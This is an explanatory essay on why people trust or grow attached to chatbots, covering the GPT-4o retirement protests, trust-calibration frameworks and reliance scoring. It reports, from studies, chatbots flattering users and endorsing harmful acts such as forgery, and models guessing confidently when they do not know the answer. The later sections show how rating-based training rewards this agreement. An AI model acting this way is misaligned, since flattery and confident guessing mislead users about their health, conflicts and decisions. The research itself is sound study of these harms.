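People can be distressed at losing a model because they relied on it, even if they weren't attached to it. Suppose a designer has spent a year fitting her work around one model and is furious when it goes. To find out whether she was attached to it, we can use Blake's mother's experiment and offer her a replacement that is just as good. If she takes it and calms down, she was relying on the old model but was not attached to it.

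Whether people check a chatbot's advice is better evidence of trust when checking is easy than when it is hard. A tenant facing eviction who cannot afford a lawyer might follow a chatbot's advice without checking it because she has no one else to ask. She trusts it by the simple test, but she would go at once to a free legal clinic if one opened next door, whereas someone who really trusted the chatbot would not bother.

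Some companion users never ask for advice, so they have none to act on or check. They show their alignment trust by telling the chatbot secrets.

Attachment is hardest to tell from trust when a user follows a companion's suggestion in order to please it. He behaves exactly as a trusting person would, and only his reasons show that he is acting out of attachment. He may not be clear about those reasons himself, and researchers who ran a diary study in Glasgow have remarked that attachment may be mistaken for emotional trust.

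### The loss of GPT-4o

Researchers can hardly take companions away from attached people to measure their distress, but OpenAI unintentionally did something similar in August 2025. When it launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o for most users without a transition period. GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers.

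Many of the protesters wrote as though someone had died. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, a user grieved because their partner was no longer recognisable on GPT-5. These users reacted to OpenAI's newer and supposedly better model much as Blake did to the second blanket.

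Other protesters had relied on GPT-4o as a tool. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Only 6.3% did both, so more than three-quarters of the posts that expressed attachment mentioned no practical dependence. Many people were angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag may dramatise their feelings, so the percentages describe the protest and not GPT-4o's users in general.

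*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief arising from attachment rather than a rational judgement that GPT-5 was less capable. Lai's counts support this reading for many of the posts, but it oversimplifies the rest. Some users found GPT-5 less creative, and they may be right even if they were also grieving for the old model. Wu, who studied 61,846 posts up to March 2026, found that users argued over whether the replacement was adequate as well as describing a relationship.

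OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so, ending a six-month reprieve. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had built the warmth people missed into later models. On a service of ChatGPT's size, 0.1% of users can still be a great many people, and the figure does not measure how much they minded losing the model.

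Shortly before GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to rebuild it. OpenAI had left GPT-4o in its API, which programmers use to connect their own software to a model, but that access is ending too. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), gave 23 October 2026 as the end date for the oldest API version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o will be removed from the API entirely.

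The campaign was still going eight months after the retirement, according to 量子位. One long-standing supporter now wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the settings of the trained model, so that people could run it themselves. He did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared his request to wanting the finished dish without the recipe.

Unlike with a blanket, it is unclear exactly what these users are attached to. It could be the model, a personality the model produced, or the history they shared with it. Lai describes earlier research on the closure of a companion app called Soulmate, in which some users tried to recreate their companions on another service and others mourned them as permanently dead. A person who is content with a convincing copy was attached to the personality, while the man who wants GPT-4o's weights seems to be attached to the model itself.

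By the test above, the grief over GPT-4o's withdrawal is good evidence that many protesters were attached to it, but almost no evidence of whether they trusted its advice. A user who posted about crying all morning might still have checked what the model told her about her medication.

### Whether trust depends on attachment

Not everyone would separate attachment from trust so sharply. Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, argues that trust is risky because we need secure attachment.

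Kirton begins with two people who are too busy to shop for dinner. John plans to take food that his flatmate always leaves in the fridge, without the flatmate knowing. Maria's flatmate has promised to bring her something. If neither flatmate goes shopping, John and Maria both go hungry, but only Maria can feel betrayed. Katherine Hawley would say this is because Maria's flatmate made a promise. Kirton replies that people sometimes feel betrayed even when nobody has broken a commitment. He cites a sailor whose ship sank and who waited hours in the water while rescuers saved the officers first. The sailor understood that this was the procedure, but he was horrified to learn that his own side thought him expendable. Similarly, two people in a casual affair may agree that neither owes the other fidelity, and one may still feel betrayed.

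Kirton thinks these people are hurt because they need to matter to others, and the other person's conduct shows that they don't. Someone without this need could be disappointed but not betrayed. If trust leaves people open to betrayal, as Baier and many after her have held, then it draws on attachment even when no one has made a promise.

This seems to leave one row of the table empty, since nobody could trust a chatbot without being attached. Kirton answers the objection that people trust plumbers they have never met by arguing that people are attached to the groups they belong to as well as to individuals. A plumber who cheats a customer makes her feel that she does not count in the wider group. He points out that people cheated by a stranger often turn to their friends to hear that it was wrong, much as a frightened child turns to her carer. The argument extends fairly easily to chatbots.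 If the man with the tablets learned that a company had released a product that guesses at doses, he might well feel that his safety had not mattered to anyone there.

Kirton's argument is persuasive about betrayal, but the attachment in it is a general need to belong, which almost everyone has, while the table concerns a felt need for one particular chatbot. The man can bring the general need to every conversation and still replace his chatbot without feeling any loss. One of Kirton's own examples also shows that people can be attached to someone they don't trust. Yolanda strongly suspects that her partner is cheating, and she is devastated when she turns out to be right.

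People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, approach strangers with the affection that most people keep for close friends. Kirton takes this as a sign that an attachment drive guides trust, but he adds in a footnote that they need not think a stranger can mend a boiler without some reason to believe it. This limit matters for advice because the drive affects whom people feel safe with more than what they think others can do.

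His account covers alignment trust much better than competence trust. A user who checks a dose with a chatbot as he would check a thermometer is like John with the fridge. The answer can harm him, but his sense of mattering does not depend on it. Someone who believes that the chatbot is looking out for her is closer to Maria. Telling her that it has no loyalty to her may hurt her, and she has a motive to reject the correction. For users like her, trust and attachment are distinct but probably not independent, and only experiments can show whether one increases the other.

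### Different harms

Attachment can hurt someone even if every answer the chatbot gave her was correct. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes immediate rises in anxiety, stress, grief and suicide-related expression after disruptions to AI relationships. Wonderly's account helps explain why such a loss can be disabling. C. S. Lewis wrote after his wife's death that nobody had told him grief felt so like fear, and Wonderly attributes that fearful feeling to lost security rather than to sorrow for the person who died. So a user who never believed her companion could suffer may still be unable to concentrate at work after losing it.

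Attached users are also exposed to every later change in the product. OpenAI said that complaints about losing GPT-4o had shaped GPT-5.1, but it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Even while GPT-4o was available, users could lose it in the middle of a conversation. Wu notes that the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system might switch models when the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. There may be good safety reasons for switching, but it removes the companion just when an attached user has turned to it for comfort.

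Of the possible harms, withdrawal from other people has the least evidence. In the word-games trial, Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a greater wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. De Freitas notes that the best studies suggesting that companions displace human company lack a comparison group that used no AI. Heavy users may still withdraw, since three hours a day with a chatbot leaves much less time for friends than ten minutes does.

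Misplaced trust harms people through false beliefs and the decisions they base on them. This happens only when the chatbot is wrong or serves someone else's interests, so a user who trusts too much can go unharmed for years. A user who is harmed may never find out. The woman who loses her companion knows that something has happened to her, but the man who halves his tablets may feel better because his dizziness stops, even though his blood pressure is rising.

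A better model would help him, but the upgrade itself may harm her. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Replacing GPT-4o may therefore have protected some people from believing things they should not have, while taking from others something they felt they needed.

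## When trust is misplaced, and how to measure it

To judge whether people's trust in a system is misplaced, we have to compare it with what the system can do. It would be reasonable for the man who halved his blood-pressure tablets to trust his chatbot if it almost never got a dose wrong. Engineers were comparing the two for autopilots and factory controls long before ChatGPT.

### Matching trust to capability

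*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) drew this work together. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. It uses calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how trust can match or fail to match a system's abilities.

Calibration concerns the level of trust. If a chatbot answers 80% of gardening questions correctly, a calibrated user expects it to be right about 80% of the time. A user who expects 99% trusts it too much, and one who expects 50% trusts it too little.

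Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A user might expect each of three chatbots to answer 75% of her questions correctly, when they actually answer 55%, 75% and 95%. Her expectations are right on average, but she trusts the worst chatbot too much and the best one too little.

Specificity describes how closely trust is tied to a particular function of a system, or to the system at a particular time. A user whose trust has high functional specificity might believe a chatbot about what a drug is for but not about the right dose for a child. If her trust also has high temporal specificity, it changes when the system does, for example when a company replaces the model overnight. Users need high functional specificity with chatbots because chatbots' abilities are so uneven.

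Poorly matched trust leads to two kinds of error, which Parasuraman and Riley gave their usual names in 1997. "Misuse" means relying on automation too much, not using it maliciously. "Disuse" means rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

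With chatbots, misuse usually means accepting wrong advice (over-reliance), and disuse means rejecting right advice (under-reliance). The same person can do both in one conversation. The man with the tablets might halve his dose because a chatbot said he could, then ignore its correct advice to have his dizziness checked.

### Trust in a quality the chatbot lacks

Some misplaced trust is a matter of degree. If a man thinks a chatbot gets doses right 99% of the time and the true figure is 90%, he is nine percentage points too confident. A woman who tells a companion app about an affair because she is sure it is loyal to her makes a different kind of mistake. The app has no loyalty, so her error can't be measured as a gap between two percentages.

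Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). The man is wrong about performance. Summarizing earlier research on trust between people, Lee and See place loyalty under purpose and discretion under process. The woman is therefore wrong about purpose, and also about process if she assumes that nobody else can read what she wrote.

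Testing the chatbot on 1,000 questions about doses would show how wrong the man was about its accuracy, but not who can read the woman's messages.

People nevertheless tend to infer a system's purpose from its performance. Lee and See describe how someone who sees a system work well may infer how it works, and from that what its designers intended. After a hundred good answers about tulips, a gardener may feel that the chatbot is on her side. Lee and See also cite research on close relationships in which trust based on understanding a partner's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. If the same is true of chatbots, a user who has imagined a good motive may keep trusting the chatbot after errors that would put off someone whose trust rested only on its accuracy.

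### Scoring what people do with advice

Researchers usually judge whether people rely on AI appropriately by observing what they do with its advice. The simplest method is to count how often people follow the advice, but that count is a poor measure of whether following it was wise. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that research often confuses how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

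Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that keeps these apart. A participant first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice, then decides again. The researchers ignore cases in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether such a participant relied on the AI or on themselves. The remaining cases give two scores:

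- Relative AI reliance. Of the cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right, this is the share in which the user switched.
- Relative self-reliance. Of the cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong, this is the share in which the user held firm.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

Suppose two users each disagree with an AI 100 times, and the AI is right in 60 cases and the user in the other 40. User A switches to the AI's answer in 54 of the 60 cases where the AI is right and in 30 of the 40 where it is wrong. User B switches in 42 of the 60 and 4 of the 40.

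| | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 54 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 64 |
| User B | 42 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 78 |

User A gets 64 cases right: 54 where she rightly switched and 10 where she rightly held firm. She followed the AI 84 times and did only slightly better than the 60 she would have got right by always following it. User B followed it 46 times and got 78 right, because he mostly switched when he should have. Following the AI less often was not enough by itself, since someone who switched at random in 46 of the 100 cases would get about 49 right.

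A user who tosses a coin to decide whether to switch will switch equally often when the AI is right and when it is wrong, so the two scores add up to 1. The further a user's total is above 1, the better she tells good advice from bad. User A's total is 0.15 above 1, and user B's is 0.60 above.

User A would do better with a more accurate AI, though. If the AI were right in 95 of the 100 disagreements and both users kept the same scores, user A would end with about 87 correct answers and user B with 71. They would do equally well if the AI were right in roughly 76% of disagreements. A habit of doubt that protects someone from a mediocre chatbot's mistakes also makes them miss good advice from an excellent one.

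User B's skill also depends on the AI making mistakes that a person can spot. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if errors had no detectable pattern, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is a better judge than the person on average, and never follow it if it is a worse one. A chatbot's fluent errors are especially hard to spot.

### How people score

Schemmer and colleagues tried the scores on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The adviser was a text-sorting program, not a chatbot. It was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the program, and scored 39% and 69%.

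The researchers seem too generous in taking the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Without highlighting, people switched in 30% of the cases where they should have and 28% of the cases where they shouldn't have, which is what one would expect if they rarely changed their minds, whether the advice was right or wrong. Highlighting widened the gap to about eight percentage points. Both groups erred mainly by relying too little on the advice, turning down well over half of the corrections available to them.

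Other participants make the opposite mistake and accept wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode incorrect AI advice only 40% of the time, and 38% when it came with an explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance, compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. But participants who saw examples also had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation, so measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the examples look like an improvement.

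In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with help from an AI, and those who overrated their own performance relied on it too little. So whether someone trusts a chatbot too much or too little depends partly on how they rate their own ability.

These results come mostly from people with little at stake in the task, such as crowd workers who lose a few cents if they misjudge a hotel review. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used lay people or online crowd workers.

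The scores also miss a kind of harm that matters more for chatbots than for hotel reviews. Suppose a woman has wrongly decided to stop taking her antidepressants, and a chatbot then agrees with her. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis found in ten of the 22 studies, would count this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues would leave it out because she might have stopped anyway. That avoids blaming the advice for a decision she had already made, but it also excludes most of the harm that sycophancy does. A flattering chatbot does harm by agreeing with people, perhaps leading them to carry out plans they had doubts about.

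### When advice is good enough to act on

Knowing how often a chatbot is right does not settle whether to act on its advice, because the stakes matter too. Suppose the advice has a probability p of being right. Acting on it brings a benefit B if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, and ignoring it brings no gain or loss. On average, acting yields

pB − (1 − p)L.

This is better than nothing only if pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(B + L) > L, so a person should act only if

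p > L / (B + L).

When the possible loss equals the possible benefit, as is roughly true of a film recommendation, the threshold is 50%, and advice that is right 90% of the time is well above it. When the loss is 19 times the benefit, B, the threshold is 95%, and the same advice falls below it. Over ten such decisions, a user would on average gain B nine times and lose 19B once, leaving her 10B worse off.

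The man with the tablets stood to gain a few days without dizziness before he could see a doctor. He risked a stroke, which is surely more than 19 times as bad. Even if he had known that the chatbot answered 90% of such questions correctly, and his trust had been perfectly calibrated, he should not have acted on its answer alone.

Ignoring advice can also cause harm. If a chatbot tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, doing nothing could kill him. Avoiding that harm is part of the benefit of following good advice, so the threshold for following it drops sharply. A rule of distrusting chatbots on all medical matters would be badly wrong in this case.

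The formula also leaves out the option of checking the advice. Suppose a phone call to a pharmacist would settle whether the advice is right. With 90% reliability and a loss of 19B, acting at once loses B on average, and ignoring the advice gains nothing. Calling first gains 0.9B on average, minus the burden of the call, because the user then acts only when the advice is right. Calling is the best choice whenever that burden is less than 0.9B.

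### Why trust in one model does not carry over to another

To use the threshold, a person needs some idea of p for the chatbot they are using. Experience with a different chatbot is a poor guide, partly because models differ greatly in whether they guess or indicate uncertainty when they lack the answer.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions from fields that include health, law and business. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it calculates the share that the model answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the setting that lets the model work longest on an answer. On the same benchmark, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon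 at 4%.

A rate of 59% means that a model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer the same 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If one answers 59% of the remaining 30 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives about 18 wrong answers, so about 80% of its answers are right. If the other answers only 4% of them wrongly, it gives about one wrong answer, so about 99% of its answers are right. A user with a 95% threshold could act on an answer from the second model but not from the first, even though both answer the same questions correctly.

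A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra gives more correct answers on this benchmark than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A user who tested it on subjects she knew well would probably be impressed, but she would learn little about what it does when it doesn't know the answer. A low rate of guessing also doesn't show that a model knows a lot, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%.

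Trust in one model does not carry over safely even to another model from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who had learned from the older model to discount confident answers would have been too suspicious of the newer one. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't strictly comparable with the 51%, because Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that models found too easy.

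Hardly any users follow these figures, and many would struggle to apply them. ChatGPT can switch models during a conversation, so a user may not know which one produced a given answer.

### Why personal advice is hard to calibrate on

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband gets much worse feedback on the advice than she gets on a weather forecast. With the forecast, she finds out the next day whether it rained, even if she ignored the prediction, and after a few months she has a good idea of how far to trust forecasts.

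A woman who asks a chatbot about her marriage has no agreed right answer to check its advice against. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* about emotional support, relationships and careers, where success depends on the person and the situation. Two sensible friends could hear the whole story of her marriage and still disagree about what she should do.

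Feedback on a chatbot's advice also arrives late. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the consequences of advice may take days or weeks to appear, and those of a divorce can take years. By then the company may have replaced the model several times, so the user's experience will be of a chatbot they can no longer use.

Worst of all, she sees only one of the two possible outcomes. If she leaves and has a miserable year, she cannot know whether staying would have been worse, so almost any result is compatible with the advice having been good. A woman who ignores the same advice and stays never sees how leaving would have gone. Neither can tell from her own experience how often such advice is right, or how much harm it does when it is wrong.

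The two reliance scores do not help much here, even apart from the lack of a right answer. They require a first decision, a piece of advice and a final decision, but a conversation with a chatbot may run to a hundred messages. If the chatbot calls the husband "controlling" early on, the woman may adopt the word and later decide to leave, apparently on her own. Because the chatbot never advised her to leave, a researcher could not identify a moment when she switched.

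Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by its results, so that a person who relied on a chatbot and didn't get the outcome she wanted has relied too much. This definition includes things people care about, such as their wellbeing, but it doesn't distinguish bad advice from bad luck. A user who acts on a film recommendation that has a 90% chance of being right has made a sensible decision, yet one time in ten she would count as over-reliant. Results are more informative across many people than for one person, particularly when researchers can compare users with similar people who got no advice.

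Researchers can also observe whether people check a chatbot's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors in the answers and tracking whether participants click on the chatbot's sources. This works for factual questions, including those that arise in a personal problem, such as who is entitled to stay in the house after a separation.

### What trust questionnaires miss

Many researchers ask people how far they trust a chatbot, which is much easier than measuring their behaviour, but the answers are only loosely related to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much participants said they relied on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations, and found a correlation of 0.425. People who reported more reliance tended to follow more advice, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation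 in how often they followed it.

Questionnaires can also miss a change in behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the influential words raised relative AI reliance by nine percentage points, while average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it. The increase in reliance was only just statistically significant, so this evidence is only suggestive. A study by He and colleagues found something similar with a tutorial that showed people their mistakes on the logic questions. Participants who had underrated themselves then relied on the AI significantly less appropriately, but the tutorial had no effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

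A trust questionnaire usually gives a single number for a whole session, so someone who followed all the good advice and rejected all the bad could give the same rating as someone who did the reverse. If the researcher also knew how accurate the system was, the rating could at best show that trust was poorly calibrated. It could not show whether trust rose and fell at the right moments, which relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance measure. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

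A trusting temperament is also a poor guide to whether someone's trust is misplaced. Lee and See describe an experiment that used a scale of complacency about automation. In one condition, where the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See think trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system.

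Questionnaires can also combine different kinds of trust into one score. Schemmer and colleagues averaged participants' ratings of four statements, including that the AI could "provide reliable support", which measures competence trust, and that it would keep the participant's "best interests in mind", which measures alignment trust. A user who thinks a chatbot is brilliant but serves its advertisers could therefore get the same average as one who thinks it is kind but often wrong.

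Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, since people sometimes follow advice they don't trust. And the woman who told a companion app about her affair made no choice that a researcher could score as right or wrong. To find out whether she believes the app is loyal to her, researchers have to ask her, and they should ask about loyalty separately from the accuracy of its answers.

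## What makes people trust a chatbot too much

Fluent writing makes people trust a chatbot more without making it more reliable. Training a chatbot to sound warm can make it less reliable while people's trust in it stays the same. Flattery seems both to raise people's trust and to make the chatbot less reliable.

### Fluent and confident answers

People take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) describes older experiments in which people judged statements more truthful when they read them in a clear font, and rated rhyming proverbs more accurate than unrhymed versions with the same meaning. This rule of thumb is reasonable with people, since someone who explains something clearly often understands it, but a chatbot writes just as clearly when it is wrong.

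A chatbot states its guesses in the same assured tone as its facts. Jaidka and Cai point out that the usual tests of AI models reward confident guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it says "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

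*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) provides evidence more relevant to medical advice than the examples of fonts and proverbs. The study compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to an answer being correct. It calls this difference the calibration gap. It also measured how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones, and calls the difference between people and models the discrimination gap.

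Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Adjusting the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps, so the model's probabilities contained useful warnings that people could not see in its ordinary wording. The man who halved his blood-pressure tablets may have been surer after three paragraphs of explanation than he would have been after a bare "yes", even if both answers were based on the same guess.

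He could have checked, but people rarely do. Jaidka and Cai cite a study that tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. People who saw an AI-written summary clicked on one of its sources in only 1% of visits. That figure overstates how much people trust the summaries, because someone who wants to know when a film starts has little reason to check. Jaidka and Cai think heavy use often reflects convenience. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two-thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half said they were willing to trust it.

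People check a chatbot's answers more when a lot is at stake, which ought to limit the damage. But Jaidka and Cai write that even careful users go back to judging answers by their fluency when under pressure or upset, and people with urgent medical questions are often both.

The conversational format may itself add to misplaced trust. In an experiment in the United States and India, people who explored political information through a chatbot reported more confidence and learned more than people who got a plain list of results. But those whose chatbot searched with GPT-4o also became worse at recognising misinformation.

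### What regular users say about their trust

In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked 24 adults why they trust chatbots for emotional support. All of them used general-purpose chatbots this way at least once a week. For two weeks they wrote a diary entry after each such conversation, and then each gave an interview. The researchers collected 92 diary entries and 75 chat transcripts.

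All 24 people mentioned convenience, and one wrote that the chatbot is "there whenever I'm in trouble". Trust also came from feeling in control of the conversation and from familiarity, which grew as the chatbot's replies seemed more personal. Having a fairly detailed idea of how chatbots work also increased trust, so knowing about the technology did not simply make people warier.

In the transcripts, Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots wrote to everyone in much the same personalised, positive and persuasive style. The style seemed to encourage trust and to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. A friend who wrote this way would show that he had paid attention to one particular person, but the chatbots used the style with everyone.

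The study had no comparison group, and everyone in it already liked using chatbots for support. The researchers excluded people who were taking mental health medication. Diaries are a good way to learn what trust feels like, but people often misjudge what caused it. A randomised trial suggests that these users misjudged the cause of their trust.

In that trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), some people had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations and others had one that could not. The memory made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot. But among people whose chatbot had no memory of them, those with a friendlier version rated it 13 points more personalised on a 100-point scale. The Glasgow diarists may therefore have felt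 known partly because their chatbots were friendly.

Volpato and colleagues cite a study of people who used generative AI for social anxiety. Those with severe symptoms came to trust it because it seemed empathetic and nonjudgmental. Those with milder symptoms trusted it less because it was inaccurate, forgot things and missed the nuances of their situation. If this pattern is general, the people in most distress are the least likely to lose trust in a chatbot because of its errors.

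### Flattery

The best experiments on what raises trust concern sycophancy. Researchers used to measure it by whether a model agreed with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied a broader kind, in which a model approves of the user. If someone writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and a chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it flatters her while contradicting her.

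Researchers tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on three sets of messages. They counted how often the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

- For 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.
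- For 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a conflict, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts whose writers the readers had found in the wrong.
- For 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Reddit's voters can be wrong, and a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would still count as sycophantic by this measure. However, Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online raters as the standard, and it is hard to think of a good reason for a model to endorse a forgery. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current, so today's rates may differ.

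Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the writer of a Reddit post. Reddit readers had blamed the writer, but participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds, and the chatbot either sided with them or did not. The table shows the effect of flattery in points on a seven-point scale.

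| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.43 | +0.45 |

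Performance trust is another name for competence trust, and moral trust, or belief in the adviser's integrity, is close to alignment trust. Flattery raised performance trust and moral trust by about the same amount, so people thought the flattering chatbot was better at its job as well as nicer. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In the imagined conflicts, people therefore trusted the adviser more when its advice was worse by the Reddit readers' standard. We cannot say whether this was also true in the live chats, because nobody knows who was to blame. The effects on trust were modest, less than half a point in the live chats, but they came from a single conversation.

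The comparison also leaves the cause of these effects uncertain. The alternative to flattery was criticism, so flattery may have raised trust, or criticism may have lowered it. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral reply for comparison, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Flattery changed people's views much more than it changed their trust, and its effect on their views did not depend on trust. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, by about half a point for performance and a full point for morals. But the flattering reply shifted their view of the conflict just as much either way. A user who says she doesn't really trust chatbots may still come away surer that her sister owes her an apology.

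A warm, chatty style had no significant effect on how sure people were that they were in the right, or on how willing they were to make amends. If anything, flattery raised moral trust less when the style was warm, though this result was barely statistically significant. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine would therefore do little good if it still agreed with everyone.

### Why training on ratings rewards agreement

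Chatbots can learn to flatter people during post-training, even though their developers do not intend it. The flattery can come from a second model, which is trained to predict which replies people will prefer.

Suppose two replies are equally accurate, but one agrees with the user, and raters prefer that one 60% of the time. To predict this, the second model must learn to give the agreeable reply a higher score. In the standard version of the method, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds,

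ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Developers then adjust the language model towards whatever scores highest. Even if raters prefer the agreeable reply only 60% of the time, it gets the higher score every time, so the adjustment always pushes in the same direction. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from where it started, which limits the effect, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

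Raters also give accurate replies higher scores, but only when they notice the accuracy. If they miss many errors, an accurate reply might score only 0.3 higher than an inaccurate one. An agreeable false reply would then score 0.11 higher than an unwelcome true one.

There is good evidence that people prefer chatbots that flatter them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more likely to say they would return for similar advice. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. Asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it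 understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

A company that collects ratings after single conversations makes matters worse, because friendliness appeals to people most at the start. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found a friendly chatbot 11 points more engaging than a cold one after the first conversation, but only 4 points more after the twentieth.

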